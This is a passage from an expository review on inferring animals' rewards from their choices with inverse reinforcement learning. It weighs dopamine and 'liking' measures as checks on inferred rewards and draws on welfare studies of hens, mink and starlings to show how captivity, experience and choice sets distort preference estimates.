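Researchers can also check a planner on subjects whose goals they know. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, studied a task where a subject moves one hand to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds. The subject can try to hold the cursor at the center or just keep it still anywhere. The researchers simulated both strategies and trained a classifier on the simulated trials. It misclassified about 6 percent of new simulated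 trials. They then told six people to use one strategy and six to use the other, and the classifier identified each person's strategy. It also indicated that one of two monkeys mostly kept the cursor still and the other mostly kept it centered.

This is better evidence than exists for most planners, but it comes from people, and the classifier could only choose between two objectives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further by learning from data how behavior relates to reward, instead of assuming it. With animals, it is hard to find examples where the reward is already known, because experimenters can control which actions earn a monkey juice but not how much it dislikes turning left.

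### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Even a well-supported model of an animal's planning will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, their earlier theoretical work found that a wrong behavioral model almost always produces an incorrect reward. That paper also describes a 2023 result for continuous actions, such as steering, in which arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

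The logarithm in the choice formula is one reason small errors can grow. Suppose a hen can sleep on the perch, on the floor or next to a hen that attacks her, with true rewards of 0, −2 and −12. If her choices are soft-optimal, she sleeps next to the attacker about once in 200,000 nights. But if she isn't paying attention on 2 percent of nights and settles at random, she sleeps next to the attacker on 0.7 percent of nights, and neither of the other probabilities changes by much more than one percentage point.

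An analyst whose model leaves out these lapses would estimate −1.95 for the floor, which is nearly right, but −4.9 for the place next to the attacker. An AI using those estimates would choose one night of attacks for the hen over three nights on the floor, although under the true rewards the night of attacks is twice as bad. The analyst could add a lapse rate to the model, but would still face the original problem of deciding whether those few nights were lapses or choices.

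Improving the behavioral model can still be worthwhile. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who confirmed that wrong models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward but found that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### Estimating an animal's discount factor

One common source of error is the discount factor, which Kwon and colleagues fixed at 0.99 in advance. An experimenter could try to measure it instead by offering an animal the same food after different delays. If the food has reward r and nothing else differs, soft-optimal choice gives

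log-odds of 5 seconds over 10 = r(γ⁵ − γ¹⁰),

log-odds of 10 seconds over 15 = r(γ¹⁰ − γ¹⁵).

Dividing the second line by the first cancels r and leaves γ⁵. If the log-odds are 2.0 and 1.0, γ⁵ is 0.5 and γ is about 0.87 per second. The log-odds for a further choice, between 15 and 20 seconds, should then be 0.5. If they are higher, the animal isn't discounting by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate note that much research finds people don't discount this way, and that hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then levels off, describes them better.

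The method assumes that the options differ only in delay, but starlings show that this assumption can fail. Kacelnik and colleagues describe birds that learned about food signals, presented one at a time, in two separate settings. In the first setting, food came after 5 or 10 seconds, depending on the signal. In the second, it came after 10 or 20. When the birds later had to choose between the two 10-second signals, they preferred the one from the second setting, where it had been the faster signal.

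In another version, starlings chose between a 10-second signal that had been the slower of its pair and a 14-second signal that had been the faster of its pair. They showed no preference. Taken alone, this result would give a discount factor of γ = 1, meaning that starlings don't care about delay. But when birds met the same two delays in a single setting, they preferred the shorter one. To estimate the discount factor, researchers therefore need to use options that the animal learned about in the same setting.

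### Hunger, decoys and inconsistent choices

Hunger during learning has a similar effect. In another experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues describe, starlings learned to peck one signal when hungry and another after being fed. The signal they learned after being fed always brought food after 10 seconds, and the one they learned when hungry brought it after 10 to 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. The birds generally preferred the signal they had learned when hungry, although longer delays affected this preference. Whether they were hungry when choosing made no difference.

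Past effort can work the same way. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* recounts that starlings preferred a signal that had once required 16 one-meter flights to one that had required four, though the reward was identical. They no longer had to make the flights when they chose, so they weren't choosing the harder work. Researchers have found that pigeons, fish and grasshoppers also value an option more if they were in greater need when they encountered it. The evidence on monkeys is less direct, but *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that their preferences stayed stable across different levels of hunger, which fits the idea of remembered values.

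The effect depends on how hungry these starlings were in the past, so adding their present hunger to the model's state would not capture it. A model that omits past hunger would assign a higher reward to one of two signals for the same food. It may predict the birds' choices well, but an AI that managed their feeders to maximize that reward could make them wait longer for the same meal.

Some patterns of choice don't fit any fixed reward. In 2001, Thomas Waite reported intransitive choices in gray jays, which preferred option A to B and B to C, but not A to C. No fixed values for the three options could produce these preferences. In 2002, Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly reported that adding a third type of artificial flower, a decoy, changed rufous hummingbirds' preferences between two others. This violates Luce's axiom, the basis of soft-optimal choice.

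Such choices don't necessarily mean that the animal plans badly. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, also found a decoy effect in starlings, and traced it to the birds' bodily state. Animals have to learn about the options by trying them, whereas people can be told. Birds trained with an extra option may therefore eat a different amount and be more or less hungry when the researchers test them, which changes their preferences.

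An analyst could explain away any inconsistency by inventing a hidden change of state, just as they could make any reward fit any behavior by choosing a suitable planner. The explanation for the starlings is stronger because experimenters can control how much a bird has eaten and see whether the decoy effect disappears. Remembered need may also be visible in the brain. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that animals prefer signals of reward that they learned about in a depleted state, and that their dopamine responses to those signals are also stronger.

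## Comparing inferred rewards with brain signals and with pleasure

Researchers can't tell from behavior whether a hen likes perches or is the reversed hen, who hates them and picks them anyway. They might be able to tell if some signal in an animal's brain or body rose whenever the animal got what it valued, because they could compare an inferred reward with that signal. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger that some neurons release when an animal gets food or water it didn't expect.

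### Reward and reward prediction error

On a common view, dopamine doesn't represent the reward itself. It represents the *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected:

prediction error = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation).

Suppose a tone sounds at rare, unpredictable moments, and a mouse then gets water with a reward of 2. At first the mouse expects nothing, so the error when the water arrives is 2. After the mouse learns that the tone predicts water, the tone has a value of 2. With γ = 0.9, the error is now 1.8 when the tone begins and 0 when the water arrives. If the water doesn't come, the error is −2. The mouse still values the water as much as before, but getting it after the tone no longer produces an error signal.

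Animals can learn from these errors. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that a positive error raises the value of the preceding cue and a negative error lowers it. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes the physical process, in which dopamine released after an unexpected reward strengthens recently active connections in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions.

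To use dopamine to choose among the rewards that fit an animal's behavior, we need to know whether it represents reward or prediction error. The two differ by γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as the shaping terms that we can't determine from behavior. For a soft-optimal animal that has finished learning, the average prediction error for an action is Q − V, or ln π(a|s). In the pen with the nest and the feeder, this is reward A. If dopamine is a reward signal and matches A, then A is the right reward. But if dopamine is a prediction error, it would match A whether the true reward was A, B or any other that fits the behavior, so we would learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the animal's choices. Recordings made while the animal is still learning would be more useful, because its first prediction errors are close to the rewards themselves.

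### Dopamine in mice without a task

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) used a fluorescent sensor to record dopamine in 14 mice exploring an empty arena in the dark. They recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, which helps to assemble sequences of movement. Software divided the mice's movements into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing, turning or grooming, with a median length of 0.4 seconds.

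Nearly every syllable came with a brief rise in dopamine. On average, these rises were almost as large as the rise when a mouse found a piece of chocolate (2.12 against 2.36 in standardized units, though the chocolate figure comes from only ten events). When a syllable coincided with a large rise, the mouse used it more over the next few minutes.

To test whether dopamine caused the increase, the researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. When they detected a target syllable, 75 percent of the time they delivered a quarter-second pulse of light that released about as much dopamine as a mouse produces naturally. The mice began to use the target syllable more often, and continued to do so in later sessions without the light. But the effect varied, and only nine of the 20 stimulated mice increased their use of the target syllables more than any control mouse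 did.

Markowitz and colleagues then trained a simulated agent with the recorded dopamine as its reward, the current syllable as its state and the next syllable as its action. The agent learned to move between syllables much as the mice did, so the researchers suggested that mice behave as if to maximize dopamine. They treated dopamine as a reward because that model fit the data better than their model of dopamine as a prediction error, but they say that other prediction-error models are also consistent with the data.

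The light experiment shows that dopamine makes a mouse repeat a movement, but not that the mouse valued the movement. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that reinforces repetition regardless of value. They trained mice to go left or right in response to high or low sounds. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose as a mouse moved toward one side. The rise shrank as the sound came to predict the movement, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. The rise didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine there during a choice made mice favor that choice later.

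This signal tracks how unexpected an action is, and Markowitz and colleagues list something similar as one possible explanation of their recordings. Location seems to matter a great deal, since Greenstreet and colleagues found ordinary reward responses just in front of the tail. Some dopamine signals may have little to do with either reward or action. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that striatal dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues with no value (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*).

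### Estimating a spread of rewards

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) used data from the same project but worked in the opposite direction, inferring rewards from the mice's movements and comparing them with the recorded dopamine. They used 159 sequences, with ten syllables as states and the next syllable as the action. Unlike the labyrinth recordings that SWIRL used, these include no water port to check the inferred rewards against, so dopamine had to serve as the check.

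Dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition between two syllables. Wu and colleagues therefore used an iterative method to estimate a distribution of rewards for each transition instead of a single number. A neural network outputs the average, spread and skew (lopsidedness) of each distribution.

1. The computer draws random rewards from the current distributions and adds them up, both for the actions the mice took and for the actions a modeled mouse would take in the same situations. This produces two distributions of total reward.
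2. It adjusts the rewards so that the real mice's totals are at least as high as the modeled mouse's at every percentile, and not only on average. A penalty keeps the rewards close to a prior, the analyst's starting assumption about them.
3. It improves the modeled mouse's policy under the new rewards, with the emphasis on bad outcomes. By default, it maximizes the average of the worst 5 percent of totals.

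The third step lets the method detect how much a reward varies. An animal that cares only about averages is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, so its choices don't reveal how much a reward varies. A cautious animal takes the certain reward. In a simulated test, a cautious agent went to a reliable goal instead of a variable one on nine trips out of ten, and the method recovered the variability from those trips.

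But nobody knows how cautious the real mice were. If a mouse judges a single choice by the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, a normally distributed reward with an average of 3.06 and a standard deviation of 1 is worth the same to it as a certain reward of 1. For a mouse that doesn't mind risk, the average would only need to be 1. The same choices therefore imply different average rewards, depending on how much caution the analyst assumes. This adds to the ambiguity that shaping creates, and Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique reward.

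The average inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine levels. The version with skewed distributions did best, ahead of a version with symmetric distributions and a method that returned a single number for each transition. It also matched the shape of the dopamine distributions more closely than Bayesian IRL did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian IRL, because its spread represents the analyst's uncertainty about one fixed reward. That uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, however much the animal's dopamine varies.

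### What a correlation of 0.3 supports

A correlation of 0.3 means the inferred rewards account for about 9 percent of the variation in average dopamine. In a test with a simulated robot, where Wu and colleagues knew the true rewards, the correlation between estimated and true average totals was 0.92. Noise in the dopamine recordings probably lowers the correlation in mice. But if half the variation in the recorded averages were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to 0.42.

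The result suggests that behavior contains some information about dopamine. But Markowitz and colleagues had already found that mice use high-dopamine syllables more often, so even a crude reward that rose with syllable frequency might correlate with dopamine. A useful baseline would be the logarithm of how often each transition follows a given syllable, which requires no IRL beyond reward A, but the paper's main comparisons are between IRL methods.

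The correlation also depends on which of the equally good rewards the software returns. Suppose dopamine in the animal with the nest and the feeder matched reward A exactly. Reward B would then have a correlation of 0.67 with dopamine. Setting v at the nest to −10 instead of 10 would give a third reward, with a correlation of −0.58. All three rewards predict the same behavior in the open pen, so the correlation is a poor measure of how well a reward explains what an animal does.

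Wu and colleagues also drew on dopamine research when they chose a skewed distribution, because earlier work had found that dopamine signals in rodents are skewed. They describe those earlier signals as left-skewed, but the recorded ones as often right-skewed and with several peaks. The method can fit a skew in either direction, so this choice didn't determine the direction of the inferred skew. A skew-normal distribution has only one peak, however, so it can't reproduce signals with several. They conclude that details such as the variability of dopamine can be "decoded from behavior alone", but this overstates the result, because knowledge of dopamine helped them choose the model.

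Neuroscience is a reasonable starting point for inferring values. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests that an AI inferring human values could start from the emotional systems that mammals share. But evidence used to make an estimate can't also be a fully independent check on it.

### Wanting without liking

Even if an inferred reward matched dopamine signals perfectly, that might not show that the animal enjoys what it pursues. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine drives the pursuit of a reward and that other brain systems produce the pleasure of getting it. They call the first "wanting" and the second "liking". They use quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling.

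To measure "liking", researchers put a solution directly into a rat's mouth and film its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do. The rat doesn't have to seek out the solution, so the measure doesn't depend on its motivation.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats in which researchers had destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still responded to sweetness with normal facial expressions of "liking". They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, which suggests that these expressions reflected the taste's value to them and weren't just a fixed reflex.

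Raising dopamine increases pursuit. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food or eat more of it, but didn't increase their "liking" expressions. Mutant mice with permanently high dopamine ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses, but didn't show more "liking" either. But opioids can increase "liking". *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, produced more positive reactions to taste.

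An analyst using IRL would observe only the pursuit of the sugar. Suppose a rat chooses sugar water over plain water in 73 of 100 trials, and in 88 of 100 after an injection that raises its dopamine. The inferred difference in reward rises from 1 to 2, although the rat's facial reactions suggest that the sugar is no more pleasant than before. For the dopamine-depleted rats, the analyst would conclude that sugar has no reward. A dopamine recording would support both mistaken conclusions. But behavior and dopamine may both track "wanting", so their agreement is much weaker evidence about pleasure than it appears.

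People can say what they like, and their answers sometimes differ from their choices. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, but insisted that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they were sampling the two equally. IRL would assign cocaine the higher reward, even though the users reported neither pleasure from it nor a preference for it.

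### How often the two come apart

The clearest separations of "wanting" from "liking" involve drugs, brain damage or mutations, so they don't show how often the two diverge in healthy animals. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that a single specification of a reward produces both the motivation to seek it and the emotion on receiving it, so evolution would need to specify each goal only once.

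Research on salt appetite supports the idea that "wanting" and "liking" usually go together. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats had enough sodium, a salty solution suppressed their licking and the activity of their dopamine neurons. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the same solution made them lick vigorously and produced larger peaks of dopamine activity than sugar had. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, salt appetite strongly increases both "wanting" and "liking". In cases like this, an inferred reward would probably be a fair guide to what the animal enjoys, if the model accounted for the animal's need for salt.

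Another objection is that dopamine may reduce animals' aversion to effort without making food more attractive. If dopamine increased "wanting", animals with more of it should choose their favorite foods more often. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments in which changing dopamine had no effect on preferences when food was free. When the preferred food took work, animals with more dopamine put in more effort. A weighted door alone, like the one the hens pushed, can't separate a stronger desire from a smaller aversion to effort, but an analyst could test for the difference by offering the same foods both with and without required work.

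Robinson and Berridge say that the field has gradually moved toward their view, citing studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced people's wanting but not their liking. They are reviewing their own theory, but the human studies matter because the participants could report what they felt. In one study, Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine were apathetic about rewards but gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. It seems safe to conclude that how strongly an animal pursues a reward doesn't always match how much pleasure it gets, though how often the two differ in an ordinary barn or cage is much less certain.

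### What other measures can miss

Facial reactions are the most direct alternative to choice for measuring pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats whose forebrain no longer controls the rest of the brain still respond to sweetness with the usual expressions, as do infants born without most of the forebrain. The paper suggests that lower parts of the brain therefore contribute to the experience of pleasure, but the expressions might equally occur without any experience.

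The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further and assumes that animals' emotional reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that we can't prove what other people feel either, and that demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. But he also argues that emotional reactions can be unconscious. In one experiment he describes, thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after seeing happy faces too briefly to notice them, but their ratings of their own mood didn't change. A "liking" face is therefore better evidence of pleasure than a choice is, but it doesn't prove that the animal feels anything.

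Judgment-bias tests try to measure mood. An experimenter teaches a rat that approaching after one tone brings food and after another brings an unpleasant noise, then plays a tone halfway between them. Researchers usually interpret frequent approaches as optimism, and optimism as a sign of good mood. But the test still relies on choices, which depend on both beliefs and rewards, so it has the same problem as the blocked door. If food is worth 2, the noise is worth −2 and the rat thinks each is equally likely, a soft-optimal rat approaches half the time. If hunger raises the value of food to 4, it approaches 73 percent of the time, with no change in its mood or expectations. The result also describes the animal's general state, so it can't show which part of the pen is responsible.

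Stress hormones avoid the problems of choice, but they indicate arousal better than they indicate whether an experience is good or bad. Fear raises them, but exercise and mating can too. Corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), the brain chemical that starts the hormonal stress response, has the same problem. Robinson and Berridge report that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, releases CRF in response to food as well as stress, and that rats will sometimes seek out stimulation of this system. Hormones also change over minutes, so it is hard to attribute a change to one turn in a maze, let alone to a syllable lasting 0.4 seconds.

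Taste is probably the best place to check an inferred reward. Researchers could estimate the reward of salt water from rats' choices, with and without sodium depletion, and film the rats' reactions to the same solutions in separate sessions. Depletion should raise both the inferred reward and the number of "liking" expressions. If a drug that increases dopamine raised only the inferred reward, the estimate would be tracking "wanting" or a change in how strongly effort deters the rats. The check would be harder to extend to a hen's perch, because researchers can't give a hen a perch without her doing something to get it, as they can with sugar water.

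## How captivity, training and experience shape the choices that are observed

A hen can show a preference for a perch only if her pen has one. The hen chose the perch over the floor on 88 nights in 100, which the soft-optimal formula converts to a difference in reward of 2.0. We can't tell from this how she would rank a tree, an outdoor run or a quieter pen, because nobody offered her any of them. She also had to sleep somewhere, so the result could have been 2.0 even if she found both places uncomfortable and the perch less so.

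The options open to an animal are its choice set. An observer who gets the choice set wrong can end up ranking the animal's favorite option last.

### A locked gate

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that learn from people but misjudge which options those people considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the plainer packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

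The robot uses the same soft-optimal rule as before, with the choice set C written in:

P(c | C) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The animal chooses from its real set, while the observer fits the rewards using an assumed one. If the assumed set includes an option the animal never had, that option still appears in the sum. The observer can then explain why the animal never took it only by giving it a low reward.

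Suppose the hen's pen has a second, higher perch behind a gate. Her true rewards are 3 for the high perch, 2 for the low perch and 0 for the floor. With β = 1, she would sleep on the high perch on 71 percent of nights if the gate were always open. The observer assumes that it is, but the keeper opens it only one night in ten. As a result, she sleeps on the high perch on 7 percent of nights, the low perch on 82 percent and the floor on 11 percent. From these choices, the observer estimates that the high perch's reward is 2.5 lower than the low perch's and 0.5 lower than the floor's, so an AI that used these estimates to furnish pens would remove the perch she likes best.

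If the gate never opened, the observer's estimate for the high perch would fall without limit. An observer who knew about the gate would still get 2.0 for the low perch and no estimate for the high one.

Freedman and colleagues simulated several ways a robot can be wrong about which options were available when a choice was made. They used four grids, with 24 pairs of real and assumed choice sets for each kind of error. They measured regret, the true reward a robot loses by learning from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. When both sets contained the best option, average regret was close to zero. When the best option was missing from the real set, and the assumed set contained everything in the real set and more, average regret was 0.23. When the best option was missing from the real set and each set contained something the other lacked, average regret was 2.06, and the worst case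 was 24.7. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so many of the errors made no difference to what the robot did.

The most serious errors occur when an animal chooses the worst of the options the observer thinks it had. Suppose a hen in a crowded barn can reach only a drafty corner and a wet one, and she picks the drafty corner. The observer overlooks the wet corner but assumes she could have reached the perch and the dry litter. She then seems to have turned down two better places, so the observer concludes that she likes drafts.

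Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes this kind of partial overlap less likely. They drew most of their choice sets at random, so their averages don't show how often each error would occur in practice. But captivity probably removes many of the options an animal would like best, and a wrong choice set did the most harm in such cases.

### Hens, cage floors and familiarity

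Animal welfare scientists have studied choice in captivity for more than 50 years, mostly through preference tests, in which an animal chooses between two or more options. *Operant animal welfare* cites a 1973 study by Hughes and Black as a simple example. In 1965, a British government committee had recommended that battery cages have floors of heavy rectangular mesh because it thought fine hexagonal wire was uncomfortable for hens. When Hughes and Black let hens choose, the hens preferred the hexagonal wire.

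The finding that hens chose fine wire is often cited as a warning against guessing what animals like. It also shows what a ranking leaves out, because the test compared only types of battery-cage floor. *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (Dawkins, 1978) found that hens preferred grass to wire, and would enter a small cage with grass rather than a larger one with wire. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens entered cages with litter even when the cages were so small that they could hardly turn around. Fine wire may have been the best of the wire floors, but that doesn't show that hens like it.

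An animal may also pass over an available option because it doesn't know what that option offers. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large indoor pen, and found no preference. Hens clearly preferred an outside run to a battery cage, but their earlier experience strongly influenced the choice. Hens that had lived outside consistently chose the run. According to Dawkins, hens from battery cages came to prefer it only after overcoming their unfamiliarity with it.

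An observer who saw only the battery hens' first few choices could have concluded that they liked battery cages. The later choices seem a better guide, because by then the hens had tried both places. But they don't show how much the run mattered to the hens, so Dawkins also tested it against food and companions.

### Charging a price

Dawkins extended this approach in 1983 with an analogy from economics. In a *demand test*, the animal has to work for what it wants, for example by pressing a lever or pushing a weighted door. The work corresponds to a price, which the experimenter raises in steps while recording how much the animal still consumes.

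The *price elasticity of demand* measures how quickly consumption falls. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* defines it as

E = (dQ/Q) / (dP/P),

where P is the price and Q the quantity consumed. If the price rises by 10 percent and consumption falls by 20 percent, E is −2. On a graph with logarithmic axes, E is the slope of the demand curve.

Suppose a mink visits a pool 20 times a day when the door weighs 250 grams and 16 times when it weighs 500. The slope is ln(16/20) / ln(500/250), or about −0.3. If the same change in door weight cuts its visits to a box of toys from 20 to 8, the slope is about −1.3. With the heavier door, the mink pushes more total weight per day for the pool (8 kg instead of 5) but less for the toys (4 kg instead of 5). Researchers call demand like that for the pool inelastic and treat it as a sign of a necessity. *Determining the value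 of preferred goods based on consumer demand* links steep declines in demand to goods of little importance, or luxuries.

Researchers also measure the maximum price paid, or *reservation price*, which is the heaviest door the animal will push to reach a resource. This connects neatly with IRL. If each gram costs the animal c, soft-optimal choice gives

ln [P(push) / P(stay)] = β(r − c × weight).

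The animal pushes half the time when the weight equals r/c. This weight doesn't depend on the consistency parameter β, so a hen's erratic choices aren't mistaken for a weaker preference. Two resources tested on the same animal can therefore be compared in grams. The comparison assumes that each extra gram deters the animal equally, which can't be true near the limit of its strength. The results also can't be compared directly with those from a stronger animal.

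### What mink paid for a pool

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, applied these measures to eight male and eight female mink from fur farms. Each lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One gave access to a pool 1.5 meters long, 0.5 meters wide and 0.2 meters deep. Five others contained, respectively, a raised platform, a spare hay nest, objects that changed daily, toys and a plastic tunnel. The last was empty, as a control for extra space. One-way doors recorded every visit, day and night.

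The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2025), in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, reports the maximum weights the mink pushed to reach each resource. These averaged 2,000 grams for the pool and 2,062 for food, a difference too small to be meaningful. The averages were lowest for the tunnel (1,312 grams) and the toys (1,281), and the other resources fell between these and the pool. A draft of the 2001 paper lists doors of up to 1.25 kg, but EFSA gives 3 kg, which fits these weights better. Demand for the pool was also the least elastic.

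Mason and colleagues then blocked some of the doors for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. It rose by 50 percent when they couldn't reach food and by 34 percent when they couldn't reach the pool, but it didn't rise when they lost the spare nest or the empty compartment. These results support the data on how hard the mink worked to reach each resource. But the mink with the largest increases after losing the pool also tended to be the most active, so the results don't settle whether the mink were distressed.

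In a later experiment by Hansen and Jensen, mink pressed a lever to get two minutes with either a pool or a running wheel, and they worked equally hard for both. Other later studies compared stereotypic behavior, meaning repetitive movements such as pacing, in mink living with and without open water. In one study, mink with water spent 10 percent of their active time on stereotypic behavior and mink without water spent 29 percent, but at least two other studies found no difference. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that a preference for something doesn't prove that an animal suffers without it, and the mink studies don't settle whether mink suffer without water.

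Records of free movement can also be a poor guide to what mink value. In another study that EFSA describes, young mink with a basin in their enclosure spent about 18 hours a day in their nest boxes and nine minutes in or beside the water. If an analyst treated each minute as a separate choice, the one-step formula would put the value of the water 4.8 below that of the nest box. Yet mink worked harder to reach a pool than a spare nest. Mink sleep for most of the day whatever else they value, and a short swim may be all they want.

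In demand tests, mink made fewer visits as the doors got heavier but stayed longer each time, so a fall in visits can exaggerate a fall in use. Hansen and Jensen avoided this problem by giving the animals a fixed two minutes of access each time they did the required work.

### Experience, hunger and breeding

A weighted door measures how much an animal wants something at the time of the test, but housing can change what it wants. Franks (2019) recounts in *What do animals want?* that rats in 1960s studies worked hard for opioids. In 1978, Alexander and colleagues found that rats living with other rats in complex enclosures avoided opioids. Someone who had seen only the earlier studies might have concluded that opioids make a rat's life better. Attempts to repeat the 1978 result have had mixed success, but the possibility that housing changes what rats want is enough to make data from barren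 cages suspect.

Poor welfare can also make an animal stop wanting something. Franks cites research in which pigs and horses in poor welfare were not motivated by sugar water. An AI that estimated their rewards from this behavior would assign sugar water a low value and might stop offering it, even though their lack of interest was a symptom of poor welfare.

Hunger can hide other preferences. *Conditioned place preference or aversion as animal welfare assessment tools* (2013) describes attempts to teach chronically food-restricted birds to associate one side of a pen with something pleasant or unpleasant. At testing, the birds showed no aversion to the unpleasant side and little preference for the side where they had received more food. They consistently went to whichever side they had not just been living on, apparently to look for food. An IRL model fitted to these choices would probably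 have assigned a reward to novelty.

Long-term interests are harder to test than short-term ones. Franks points out that it is easy to ask a zebrafish whether it wants bloodworms and hard to ask whether it wants to be healthy. One study found no evidence that pigs would work for a rubber mat, although other work had shown that mats improve their thermal comfort. *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* describes the opposite case, in which an animal overeats and becomes obese when it can eat as much as it likes. A low discount factor would describe this behavior, but it wouldn't show that ill health matters less to the animal when it comes.

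Selective breeding can change what animals want over generations. Danish mink farmers, for example, must by law breed from confident, exploratory animals and exclude fearful ones. A reward estimated from the descendants' behavior partly reflects what suited the farmers. But breeding doesn't necessarily remove old motivations. Mink had been bred in captivity for more than 70 generations before Mason and colleagues' experiment, and they still worked as hard for a pool as for food.

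An animal may also stop trying. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that they couldn't stop. When the dogs could later escape shocks by jumping a barrier, most of them didn't. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. In the earlier formula for the blocked door, the animal has come to believe that its chance q of success is close to zero, so even a large gain produces no effort. An observer who assumed that the dogs knew they could escape would infer that they didn't mind the shocks. *Updating the Five Provisions* makes a related point about housing, arguing that options without different consequences are not genuine choices.

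Finally, a demand test can't easily measure the value of having a choice, because every animal in the test already has one. Franks argues that these tests therefore underestimate the value of going from no choice to some choice. They also treat work as something animals would rather avoid, although many animals will work for food even when they have free food beside them. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes capuchin monkeys that sometimes picked the icon they liked less, because an icon that went unpicked shrank and eventually disappeared. A model whose state left out the shrinking would assign too high a reward to the less-liked icon.

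### Whether animals have adaptive preferences

Philosophers worry that a person with few options may come to want only what is available, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Satisfying such *adaptive preferences* may do little to improve a bad situation. A caged hen might likewise be content with her cage because she has few options.

The animal evidence only partly fits the idea of adaptive preferences, in which animals stop wanting what they can't have. Battery hens' initial reluctance to use the run looks like an adaptive preference, but it faded with familiarity, so caution or ignorance explains it at least as well. The mink still wanted to swim, though they had never had open water before the experiments and had only two days to explore it before testing. The opioid studies suggest that barren housing may create a want that wouldn't otherwise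 exist, which is almost the opposite of an adaptive preference.

According to EFSA, Vinke and Spruijt raised mink with a small bowl of water and then took it away for four months. These mink showed more stereotypic behavior and fur chewing than mink that had never had a bowl. The mink that never had one may have adapted, or they may not have known what they were missing. In either case, an AI that watched only those mink would see little sign that anything was wrong.

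The analogy with people is weakest when we try to correct the preference. We can ask people whether they would still want the same thing if they knew more and had better options. *Animal Business* tries to apply this to a hungry sow that someone lures away from her piglets with food and then separates from them permanently. It suggests that she would probably have stayed if she could have foreseen the result. The paper's judgment is plausible, but the sow can't confirm it.

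The closest substitute for reflection is to let an animal live with each option for a while before it chooses. This works for a run or a pool but not for a permanent separation, and it doesn't establish which upbringing should count as normal. Franks thinks there may be no single normal motivation for a given resource. If so, some of the wants an AI is supposed to learn would depend on how people decide to keep the animal.

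### How welfare scientists improve the tests

Fraser and Matthews, in *Preference and Motivation Testing* (1997), warned against confusing preference with familiarity. The simplest remedy is to let animals get to know the options first. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, gave mice 24 hours with each drink before having them choose. Researchers can also repeat the test. Maia and Volpato (2016), in *A history-based method to estimate animal preference*, had Nile tilapia choose repeatedly between colors and gave recent and older choices different weights.

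Pfefferle and colleagues also warn that an apparent lack of preference may mean the test has failed. In one maze experiment, mice known to prefer almond milk to apple juice went to both equally often and rarely drank either. The one-step formula would return a difference of zero, and the estimate would be precise if the mice made enough visits.

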